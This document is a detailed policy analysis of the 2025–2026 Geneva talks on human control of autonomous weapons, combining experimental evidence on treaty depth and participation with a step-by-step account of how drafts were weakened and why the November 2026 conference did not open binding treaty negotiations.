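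A few visible free riders greatly reduced what their groups contributed. The six groups that gave 50 chips or fewer had an average of 1.66 members who gave five chips or fewer in the first round, compared with 0.09 in the eleven groups that gave at least 75. Members who had been willing to cooperate cut their second contribution when they saw others holding back. An ideal for human oversight could fail in the same way if one or two prominent states openly ignore it. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review itself did harm, though they mention that other non-binding arrangements have undermined cooperation by giving people another source of frustration. They recommend combining review with other measures.

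### A minimum that the members set themselves

An experiment by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, comes closer to a floor standard. They put 500 students into groups of ten for ten rounds. A player who gave q tokens lost q² points, and each token earned everyone in the group 10 points. A purely selfish player would therefore give 5 tokens, although the group would earn the most if everyone gave 50.

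The researchers compared five sets of rules. In three of them, players first decided whether to join a coalition, and those who stayed out could give what they liked.

| Rule | Average coalition size | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition, everyone gives what they like | none | 12.3 |
| Members must give what is best for the coalition | 3.50 | 12.1 |
| Members must give half of that | 3.22 | 8.5 |
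| Members propose minimums, and the lowest binds them | 5.07 | 14.8 |
| All ten must propose minimums, and the lowest binds everyone | 10 (compulsory) | 22.1 |

The third row directly tests the theory that modest commitments achieve more. Under the strict rule, each member had to give 5 tokens for every member of the coalition, so members of a three-member coalition gave 15 each. Finus and Maus's argument implies that halving this duty should make a coalition of six stable. But coalitions were no larger than under the strict rule, and contributions fell. This is only one experiment with one size of reduction, but it suggests that fixing a low floor in advance may not bring in reluctant states. Unlike the states in the ten-state example, the students could gain by staying out and letting others contribute.

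Coalitions grew when members could set the minimum themselves, even though the lowest proposal became the minimum for everyone. Members made their proposals after learning how many others had joined, so joining did not commit them to any particular level. Dannenberg and colleagues think this made joining less risky. States in Geneva have a similar protection because they negotiate the text before deciding whether to accept it.

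On average, members contributed 83 per cent of what would have been best for their coalition, and this share fell as the coalition grew. *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), the published version of the study, describes this as a trade-off between participation and commitment. Members could exceed the minimum, but 65 per cent of their contributions exactly matched it. Negotiators who agree on a low minimum should therefore not count on most parties exceeding it.

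Contributions were highest when all ten players had to take part, although any one of them could have reduced the minimum to zero. Players raised their proposals over time, and contributions rose from round to round, while they fell in the groups without any agreement. This contrasts with the law of the least ambitious programme, which might lead one to expect very little from such a rule. The students could raise contributions because they all had the same interests, and each would have earned the most under a minimum of 50. Some groups still failed because one or two members kept proposing low figures. Delegations in Geneva differ in what they want, so the least willing state may hold out for a weak rule because it prefers one. The statistical evidence is also thin, with only ten groups under each rule. The advantage over having no agreement is significant at the 10 per cent level but not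 at the usual 5 per cent. The evidence for the difference in coalition size is much stronger.

Changing the voting rule may help less than its supporters hope. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compares coalitions that decide their commitments by unanimity, qualified majority and simple majority. The voting rule affected the depth and breadth of cooperation but did not significantly change the players' overall welfare, which suggests that gains in one roughly offset losses in the other. The two-thirds majority that Rosert recommends for the CCW could similarly produce a stronger text with fewer parties.

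### When people know where the danger starts

Non-binding promises work much better when everyone knows exactly how much effort will prevent a disaster. In an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg (*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*), groups of ten people could buy chips to avoid a heavy loss for every member. They first proposed a group target and made individual pledges, none of them binding. Eight out of ten groups avoided the loss when they knew that they needed 150 chips. Four out of ten did when they knew only that the threshold was between 145 and 155, and none did when the range was 140 to 160 or wider.

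*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) found a similar pattern with 240 people at an Australian university. Groups of six played ten rounds, and each player stood to lose 90 per cent of any remaining money if the group's payments fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these received a warning that narrowed the range. Cooperation improved, though not reliably, when the warning narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, but not when it narrowed it to between $84 and $156.

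Crossing a danger threshold of this kind hurts everyone, whatever they have signed, while crossing a legal floor has only the consequences that the parties attach to it. The groups with uncertain thresholds could also name an exact target, so their results give little support to the idea that a precise legal floor would help states coordinate. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, proposals, pledges and contributions in such experiments match closely when players know the threshold. When they don't, pledges tend to fall below proposals, and contributions below pledges.

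The same paper describes an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues with a known threshold. Three rich players had at first given nothing, while three poor ones had given the maximum. Players were much more likely to avoid the loss when they could make non-binding pledges, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor were willing to believe them. An unenforced promise can therefore be enough if each party wants to do its share once it trusts the others to do theirs.

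In human oversight of weapons, nobody can say how many hurried approvals it would take before an autonomous weapon starts a war, and a state that neglects oversight may face no consequences for years. States that sign an ideal are therefore more likely to behave like the groups that did not know the threshold.

### Which treaties governments ratify

The best direct evidence on depth and participation comes from 211 global environmental treaties. Bernauer and colleagues counted how many countries had ratified each treaty by 2006, adjusted for how long it had been open, and recorded features such as quantified targets. Treaties with quantified targets attracted 30 per cent fewer ratifications than otherwise similar treaties. If every country counts equally, each remaining party would have to change its conduct by about 43 per cent more to make up for that loss.

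Monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference to the number of ratifications. Treaties with procedures for settling disputes had 29 per cent more ratifications. Those that offered financial or technical help to all members had 79 per cent more, and those that reserved it for developing countries had about seven and a half times as many. A minimum threshold for human oversight might therefore lose fewer parties if it came with help to train operators or test systems. However, the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons don't need this help, so it would mainly attract countries whose restraint matters less.

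These results do not show that governments willingly accept strict supervision. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that many of the monitoring and enforcement provisions may exist mainly on paper. They also could not study treaties that negotiators failed to conclude, or tougher drafts that negotiators had weakened to keep countries from dropping out, so they think they probably underestimated how much specific obligations deter governments. The main results held when they separately analyzed richer and poorer countries, larger and smaller ones, and democracies and autocracies.

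The 30 per cent figure is hard to apply to human oversight. The researchers counted an obligation as specific only if it contained a number, such as an emissions target. Both "appropriate human control" and "a person approves each target" would therefore count as unspecific, although the second is much easier to breach. The coding also doesn't measure how demanding the number is, so a target that every country already meets counts the same as one that would require a country to close half its power stations. Counting ratifications gives a major military power the same weight as a country with no army.

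*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade regime, reports that the few tests comparing different treaties have found little support for a trade-off between depth and membership, citing Bernauer and colleagues as an example. That summary is fair for monitoring and enforcement but too strong for quantified targets. The study also connects the weak results to Gilligan's argument about treaties that let members set different policies, so the results are less reassuring for a treaty that sets the same minimum for every member.

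### From students to states

The students played for a few euros or dollars. None had to get a deal through a parliament, worried that another player might one day attack them, or represented a government that could gain from having no agreement. Each of these differences undermines some findings more than others.

The absence of domestic politics matters most for the bargaining experiments. A seller can change an asking price on the spot, while a diplomat usually arrives with instructions and must refer any large concession back to the capital. Focusing on targets may still influence the officials who write those instructions, but the experiments did not test that. In the coalition game, joining was binding at once, whereas a government can sign a treaty that its parliament then refuses to approve. The ratification data already reflect the need for parliamentary approval, so this objection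 does not undermine the finding on quantified targets, at least for environmental treaties.

Security rivalry changes the incentives more deeply. In the coalition game, every token contributed benefits all players equally. If two players cared only about finishing ahead of each other, neither would contribute, because each loses what it gives and gains no advantage from the shared benefit. A purely selfish player would still give 5 tokens. A binding minimum takes the same amount from both rivals and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Rivalry should therefore weaken a voluntary ideal more than it weakens a minimum that binds both sides. The researchers did not test this inference from the payoffs. It also assumes that the minimum burdens both sides equally, which is unlikely when one army relies on autonomous weapons and the other does not.

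The high contributions under compulsory participation are the least useful result for the CCW because nobody can force a state to accept a protocol. A veto is also much more dangerous when its holder prefers a weak rule. The comparison between imposed and self-chosen minimums is more relevant because states also choose whether to join, but it remains untested among parties with conflicting interests.

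Of the experiment's findings, the gap between promises and conduct applies best to real negotiations. Barrett and Dannenberg found it among students, and they note that the national pledges made before the Paris conference also fell short of the goal those countries had set. The students could see every chip that the others gave, whereas governments would know far less about one another's military decisions. This makes it easier for governments to promise more than they do, which is a reason to expect a k well below 27 per cent for human oversight. But the experiment left out public attention. If journalists and campaigners can find out how an army supervises its weapons, a government may do more than a student graded only by four anonymous players.

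## How did the human control text for autonomous weapons change?

Two rival phrases for human oversight were already in use when the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. The British campaign group Article 36 had called for "meaningful human control" in 2013, and a 2012 US Defense Department directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The 2023 version of the directive keeps this requirement. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026.

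"Meaningful" implies a minimum quality that "appropriate" does not. An operator who has two seconds to confirm each target is arguably not exercising meaningful control, but the appropriate level for some weapons might be very low. "Judgement" and "control" also differ. An officer can exercise judgement by deciding to launch a weapon and choosing where to send it, whereas control suggests that someone can still affect what the weapon does afterwards.

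From 2024 the chair of the expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, developed the rolling text, a draft set of elements for a possible instrument. Its phrase for human oversight was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which kept both nouns and left out "meaningful". According to Digital Watch, the version of 8 November 2024 treated human control and judgement as essential with regard to the use and effects of autonomous weapons. That wording stresses the importance of control but does not explicitly make it a breach to use a weapon without it.

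Campaigners noticed the loss of "meaningful". UNODA lists a side event at the September 2026 session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, still used the older phrase that November in *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

### The draft of 18 December 2025

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), dated 18 December, has five parts, which delegates call boxes. Its wording was provisional, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", and delegates had not decided whether the eventual instrument would be binding. The verbs therefore show what kind of standard each provision would set if states adopted it as written.

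| Wording | What it applies to | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| "It is prohibited" | Using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with international humanitarian law; using weapons whose effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited as that law requires; attacking civilians | Floor |
| "shall refrain" | Manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Floor |
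| "must" | Holding individuals accountable, suppressing violations, investigating incidents | Floor |
| "is needed" | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Between the two |
| "should ensure" | Five measures for putting that judgement and control into practice | Aspiration |
| "should" | Legal reviews, testing, training, and steps against biased data and automation bias | Aspiration |

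Most of the floors repeat existing law. Armies may not attack civilians with any weapon, and a weapon that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law is by definition unlawful to use. The paragraph on manufacturing and transfer could have added more to existing law, because humanitarian law mostly regulates how armies use weapons, but it allowed states to keep a minimum quantity of the forbidden weapons for training and for developing countermeasures.

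The draft uses weaker verbs for human control, the main subject of the talks. It describes human control as "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. A campaigner could read this as requiring human control in every use, while a defence ministry could read it as describing a means of compliance and argue that no one had broken the rule if an unsupervised weapon struck only lawful targets. An explicit ban on using autonomous weapons without human control would rule out that argument.

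The next paragraph lists five measures through which states "should ensure" human judgement and control. The words "inter alia" (among other things) introduce the list, so states can also choose other methods.

Measure A is a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives "due regard" to ethical considerations. It does not require anyone to approve individual targets, so an officer could assess the legal obligations once, before launch, and then let the weapon find its own targets.

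Measure B comes closest to something an inspector could check. Under it, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out on its own. But the draft contains no figures, so a time limit of either twenty minutes or three weeks could satisfy the measure.

Measure C would prevent a system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. A drone sent to attack radar stations, for example, could not switch on its own to attacking the lorries parked beside them. States would still have to agree on which changes are significant.

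Under Measure D, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" give it a mechanism that destroys or disables it. Because of the "and/or", even this aspiration does not always include a human ability to stop the weapon. A missile that nobody can recall would satisfy the measure if it destroyed itself after an hour.

Measure E would confine autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". Read literally, this would bar them from targeting soldiers as well as civilians. Of the five measures, it would have been the most demanding for an army that wants to attack enemy troops with autonomous weapons.

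If states had put this text into a treaty unchanged, a state could have ignored all five measures without breaching the paragraph containing them. It would have breached the treaty only if it also broke one of the floors, for example by attacking civilians. A later paragraph does say that states "must" take the measures into account when they design, develop and use autonomous weapons, but a state could consider a measure, reject it and still comply.

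The fourth box begins with the words "in addition to their legal obligations", which mark its contents as voluntary. In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked delegates to delete the phrase because it wanted the text to become a binding instrument (*Box IV*, 2026). Some observers also wanted a stronger control standard. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a few wanted the draft to emphasise that humans must always retain judgement and control, but most thought it was a good basis for negotiations.

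### The July draft and the ICRC's baseline

The chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, describes the draft's main provisions. The draft still required human judgement and control, with four measures to put them into practice, but no longer included the restriction to military objects. It also required the operation of autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the December version had not.

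These four qualities directly affect oversight. To set sensible limits on a weapon's mission, an officer must be able to predict what the weapon will do within those limits and rely on it to stay within them. Traceability and explainability matter more after a strike, when an investigator needs to find out why the system chose a target and who was responsible.

In its paper, the ICRC urged states to keep the July draft "as a baseline", including the definition of an autonomous weapon, the prohibitions, the four control measures in their existing detail, and the requirements for testing and predictability. It considered this enough to start negotiating a binding treaty. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars.

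The ICRC argued that it was hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks. The law protects fighters who are surrendering or wounded, as well as civilians who look like fighters. Armed groups, criminals and police forces might also acquire such weapons. The reason for the second addition is that a target's status can change quickly. A tank remains a military objective, but a civilian bus becomes one while it carries soldiers and is protected again once they get off, so a weapon programmed to attack the bus may strike too late.

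Keeping the two lists separate let the ICRC support the draft without implying that it was good enough. The ICRC said the additions were needed so that the text would not "merely restate" humanitarian law. It was fairly clear about which list mattered more in the short term, urging states to adopt the elements and continue working on them in treaty negotiations. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, repeats its larger demand for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

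Human Rights Watch took a similar approach at the expert group's final meeting. In a statement delivered on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked delegates to adopt the July draft or something stronger, and to leave other improvements for treaty negotiations. It also recommended linking the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

### The last week in Geneva

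On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft from which he had removed the paragraph on manufacturing and transfer. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, and that "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. He therefore left the matter for possible future negotiations.

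Settling for an aspiration when negotiators could not agree on a minimum requirement could have done harm here. If a declaration says that states "should" refrain from making a weapon they may already be forbidden to make, it gives them a reason to treat the ban as optional, a risk John Jackson warned of in 1969. Austria and Brazil both regretted losing the paragraph but did not insist on restoring it.

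Several delegations then said the revised draft was the least they could accept. Switzerland called it "a minimum substantive basis" and warned that further deletions could put the whole package at risk. Austria also called it a minimum, and Brazil considered any further dilution untenable. South Korea, by contrast, was ready to accept the text as it stood.

The text was weakened further, and all of them still joined the consensus. The draft of 3 September was evidently above their reservation points, whatever they had said during the talks. Even a weaker text was worth having, because without an agreed report, three years of work would have produced nothing to take to the November review conference. Russia and the United States had less to lose from a failure to agree. Both opposed a new binding instrument because they thought existing law was enough, according to a Reuters report carried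 by ThePrint.

American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day of negotiations, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave, according to an IANS summary of a *Washington Post* investigation. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. The *Post* relied on documents and on three people familiar with the discussions, and neither government responded to its questions. Austria later complained of fundamental changes that "a few delegations" had introduced at the last minute, which broadly supports this account.

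According to IANS, the two delegations removed a requirement for humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The closest provision in the December draft, and in Human Rights Watch's description of the July draft, called for a human in the chain of command to assess whether the law was being followed. Neither version required a person to approve every target. Unless delegates added such a rule during the last week, the two delegations removed something weaker than the IANS report suggests.

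The chair stopped the clock on the evening of 4 September, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline without formally missing it. Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, but the report is officially dated 4 September.

### The adopted report

The adopted text still requires control and judgement to comply with the law. Human Rights Watch lists the references that states removed, and France named further gaps when delegates discussed the report the following week.

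| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | Included | Included | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Included | Removed |
| Limits on a system changing its own mission | Included | Included | Absent, according to France |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent | Included | Removed |
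| Design and development | Included | Included | Removed |
| Law that human control should serve | International law, particularly humanitarian law | The same | Humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |

Türkiye was still commenting on the limits on changing a mission on the afternoon of 4 September, so they seem to have been removed in the final hours. The safeguards on reliability also stayed in the text until late in the week. Armenia welcomed them on 3 September, when the chair was still trying to save a paragraph whose terms some delegations did not regard as agreed legal language. The adopted report has a looser requirement that people can understand how autonomous weapons will be used and what effects to expect.

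In the adopted report, the word "human" probably no longer qualifies "control". In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the report's adoption, the American delegation refers repeatedly to "control and human judgment". The chair used the same order, as Türkiye had on 4 September. This order would be odd unless the speakers were following the report. Italy and France still spoke of human judgement and control, so some delegations may see no difference.

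A state that wanted to exploit the difference could argue that software which keeps a weapon inside its assigned area is a form of control, if a person used judgement in setting that area. Italy's summary makes this argument more plausible because it describes human judgement and control as exercised "directly or indirectly". An officer who sets a weapon's limits on Monday and does not watch it on Tuesday could claim to be controlling it indirectly. That claim may be reasonable for a missile that flies for ten minutes, but it is much less reasonable for a drone that searches for targets for days.

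The removal of design and development matters because engineers make many of the decisions that later oversight depends on. For example, an operator can't recall a weapon that was built without a way to recall it. The US directive covers design, development and testing (annotated copy published by the American think tank CNAS, 2023), so the international text is narrower in this respect than the Pentagon's own rules.

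It is less clear how far the report narrows the applicable law. Human Rights Watch says that it now refers only to humanitarian law, but the chair described the control requirement as serving "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include human rights law. Neither wording cancels existing law. On 1 December 2025, states affirmed in the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) that human rights law also applies to autonomous weapons. Still, a treaty based on the report would start without an explicit link to human rights law, which governs police forces, and the ICRC is worried about the possible use of these weapons by police.

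Delegates also changed the definition of an autonomous weapon, which determines where the control requirement applies. The December draft described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The report instead describes a combination "operating together" that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), thinks this may cover much more than its drafters intended. Under the December draft, a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, a sensor or computer in a large military network might count because it could contribute to an autonomous strike, even if it had never done so.

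The chair disagreed, and said that the new words meant the same as the old ones. He also put on record that a weapon falls within the definition because of what it can do, whatever its makers designed it for. But the definition distinguishes between a category of targets, such as enemy tanks, and a specific group that military personnel have identified, such as one particular column. It covers a weapon that selects targets from among all the tanks it finds, but apparently not one sent against the column, so the requirement for control would not apply to the second weapon even if it attacked each tank without further human involvement.

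### Türkiye on "must" and Russia on the forms of control

On the afternoon of 4 September, before the final edits, Türkiye explained how it understood the mandatory language. According to a United Nations transcript, it said that each "must" reflects existing obligations and applies to a state only as far as that state's own obligations go. It gave legal reviews of new weapons as an example. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires these reviews, but Türkiye is not a party to it and did not want anyone to treat the report as evidence that customary law requires them of every state. Türkiye added that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control.

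On this reading, "must" sets a separate floor for each state at the level of its existing duties, rather than a common floor, so no state has to change its conduct. All ten states in the example could join, but they would only be promising to obey rules that already bound them, so the agreement would have no depth and total practice would not rise.

Türkiye was speaking only for itself, and another party could reject its interpretation. But the drafting gives that interpretation some support. The chair had told delegates on 3 September that he had amended several paragraphs to reflect differences in national obligations. The report also presents the elements without prejudging the nature of any future instrument, a qualification that Türkiye called essential to its consent.

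Russia objected more to the content of control than to its legal status. At the preparatory meeting, it called human control an important means of ensuring compliance with humanitarian law, but said that states should choose its specific forms and methods. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and suggested that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

Some discretion is unavoidable because the same method of supervision would not suit every weapon. A ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, while a drone following a supply convoy may have hours. The term "context-appropriate" already allowed for this discretion, and the December measures limited it by listing things a state should do in any context, such as restricting the area and duration of a mission. Under Russia's approach, a state could agree that human control is necessary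 and then decide that its own current methods are sufficient. Austria warned against this outcome, a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law.

The requirement for control may have remained in the text through the last night partly because Russia already accepted the general principle. Specific measures were harder to reconcile with Russia's view, and Panama complained that the adopted report lacked some of the practical guidance on applying human judgement and control.

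### Foundation or restatement

In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". He acknowledged it was nobody's preferred text, but considered it a milestone that would let work under the convention continue from a stronger position than ever before. Over three years, the group had held 30 days of formal meetings and agreed on a definition, a set of prohibitions, a requirement for control, and measures on risk and accountability. The United States, which had helped remove some of the content, also praised the paragraphs on control. It said the group had run out of time on other questions, such as when states should review modified weapons.

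Several governments that wanted more still considered the result usable. Switzerland called it a starting point and said the missing elements should return in later work. Human Rights Watch described the report as "significantly watered down" but, in the same article, called it a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations. Earlier drafts had also received broad support. In September 2025, 42 states called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), and the number passed 70 a year later.

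The less favourable reading is that the report mostly restates existing law. The ICRC had raised this concern about the stronger July draft, and states then removed several of the provisions that went furthest beyond general legal principles. Supporters and opponents of a treaty also agree that the elements have no legal force of their own, including Panama, which asked for new prohibitions, and Türkiye, which opposed any binding instrument.

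This reading describes the text more convincingly than the chair's does. The mandatory verbs mostly applied to duties that states already had, and the more specific guidance on oversight was either optional or dropped in the final edits. An army that already claims to keep its weapons under control could accept the whole report without changing how it trains operators or plans strikes.

A restatement can still be useful. Before 2026 the parties had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and the American delegation said they had long been unable to reach one. Humanitarian law also developed on the assumption that people would make the decisions in war, so there was little reason for it to state that weapons need human control. A government that now argued for abandoning that control would have to contradict a report it had allowed to pass. The report might therefore influence military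 lawyers, who must advise on weapons long before any treaty exists. India proposed that states use future meetings to discuss how they are implementing the elements at home, which could show whether the report has had this influence.

The chair's claim about a stronger position is harder to assess, because the record also includes the deletions. A delegation that wants a treaty to require predictable weapons can cite the July draft, but its opponents can reply that the group considered the requirement and took it out. The chair used the record in this way on 4 September, when he noted that delegates had considered but not adopted proposals to define autonomous weapons by their purpose. As long as the parties decide by consensus, any state that wants to restore a deleted provision will need the consent of the states that removed it.

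## Why did the November 2026 conference not open treaty negotiations?

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. It had to decide what would follow the expert group's September report, because the group's mandate was about to expire. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" and could keep it out of the decision because the parties decide by consensus. It is less clear whether the majority could have achieved more with a more modest proposal.

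### What governments asked for

The most ambitious proposal came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. According to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), they wanted the expert group to meet for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol that year. They proposed no specific prohibitions, and negotiators would build on the elements in the September report. So the seven were asking for a legally binding protocol soon, and left how strict its standard would be for later.

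Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed allowing an extra year. His draft mandate of 23 October, which Løvold describes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), provided for fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol.

The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding text. In a paper of 4 November, it argued that governments could revise such a text as technology and military practice changed, and apply it at once, without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly. It had held this position since at least 2023, when the State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was not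 the right time to start negotiating a binding instrument. According to the outlet's summary, the United States worried that a treaty would hold back useful, even life-saving, technology in the countries that complied with it.

Russia opposed negotiations of any kind. According to Jurist, a legal news service, Russia repeated its view of existing law and cited its 2024 paper, in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

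Several American allies also had doubts about a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel had resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Either option would have let drafting begin without a commitment to a fully binding text.

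In a 2024 submission to the UN, Japan explained that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and that rules would be effective only if every relevant state took part, including those with advanced technology. The submission appears in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report that also compares the main proposals with the decision the conference adopted.

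| | Text to produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in one year |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year for two years |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year for five years |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year for two years |

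### Counting the supporters

In August, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Of these, 66 were CCW parties, just over half of the convention's membership. The count began with a joint position that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted for a larger group. The group said it was ready to negotiate "an instrument", which leaves the legal form open, so a government could join the list and still oppose a binding protocol.

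The campaign's later count, which it published midway through the conference as *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, was about legal form. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. A government open to negotiating may still reject the result, so 98 is probably an upper estimate of firm support during the conference. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they made up 77 per cent of its membership, more than the two-thirds majority that Rosert recommends as a fallback.

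Counts of supporting states are less useful for predicting the conference when the question is more general. Løvold also cites a list of 130 countries that have signalled support for a new treaty, but the CCW has fewer parties than that, so some of those countries had no say in the decision. Only about a dozen states backed the more specific demand for the one-year deadline.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

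Russia's first objections were procedural. The day before the conference, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the long-standing practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. Delegates avoided the veto by meeting informally, but Russia kept the observers out. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

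Most of what outsiders know about the final negotiations comes from Løvold, who works for the Lex International Fund and advocates a treaty. He followed the wording as it changed on the screen in a closed meeting:

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
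| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, and develop new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | First a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then the same instrument without the presumption |
| Around 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
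| By 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework to which states add protocols. The phrase may have been useful because it kept the word "protocol" while suggesting something looser. During the night the treaty's supporters gave up that word too, along with any commitment to a binding result. By 2:00 they were defending only the verb and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, both of which were removed after Russia reportedly objected.

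A government that agrees to "negotiate" a text usually accepts that the aim is a deal, while one that agrees to "elaborate" a text promises only to help write it, although delegates will have to draft and bargain in either case. According to delegates in the corridors, the head of the Russian delegation said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. This may have been true, or it may have been a tactic, since other states can do little to persuade a diplomat who has no authority to agree. Either way, a draft calling for negotiations had been circulating for four weeks, so Moscow had had time to send new instructions.

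Other reporting supports the outline of this account but not every step. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes a draft seen on Friday that would have had states "progressively develop further rules", which matches Løvold's description of that afternoon's text. It also says Russia repeatedly took the floor that day to object and propose minor amendments. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) says the deal was announced at 4:30 on Saturday morning. Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline, but the last objections he records came from Russia alone.

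### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The conference's final document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons. It tasks the expert group with producing, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the document, the group must consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states implement it, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. The group must then recommend in its report the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

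The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will report on progress to the parties' annual meeting on 10–12 November 2027, and the full report is due at the 2028 meeting. The conference also formally endorsed the September elements and added a full-time post to the convention's support staff.

Løvold's description of this as an instrument with "no clear content" is too harsh, since the mandate names a body of law and three questions about it, but he is right that its legal status is unsettled. The mandate also provides less meeting time than any of the three proposals. It allows 20 days, at ten a year for two years, compared with 25 in the seven states' proposal, 30 in Schialer's and 50 in the United States'.

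The previous mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, so agreeing in November to start writing the instrument itself went a step further. The United States gave up little by agreeing, because it had already said in a 2024 submission to the UN that the old mandate pointed towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument".

### Did the supporters ask for too much?

One possible explanation is that the treaty's supporters asked for too much at first. They demanded a binding protocol within one or two years and got no commitment to one. Cautious governments might have been able to accept a more modest opening proposal before positions hardened. The supporters made their most modest offer eight hours after the conference was due to close, when few capitals were likely to send new instructions.

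Russia's objection to the 2:00 text weakens this explanation, because that text no longer required a binding result. In October, Russia and the United States had also voted against a General Assembly text that called only for negotiations on "an instrument". A lower opening demand would therefore probably have met the same refusal.

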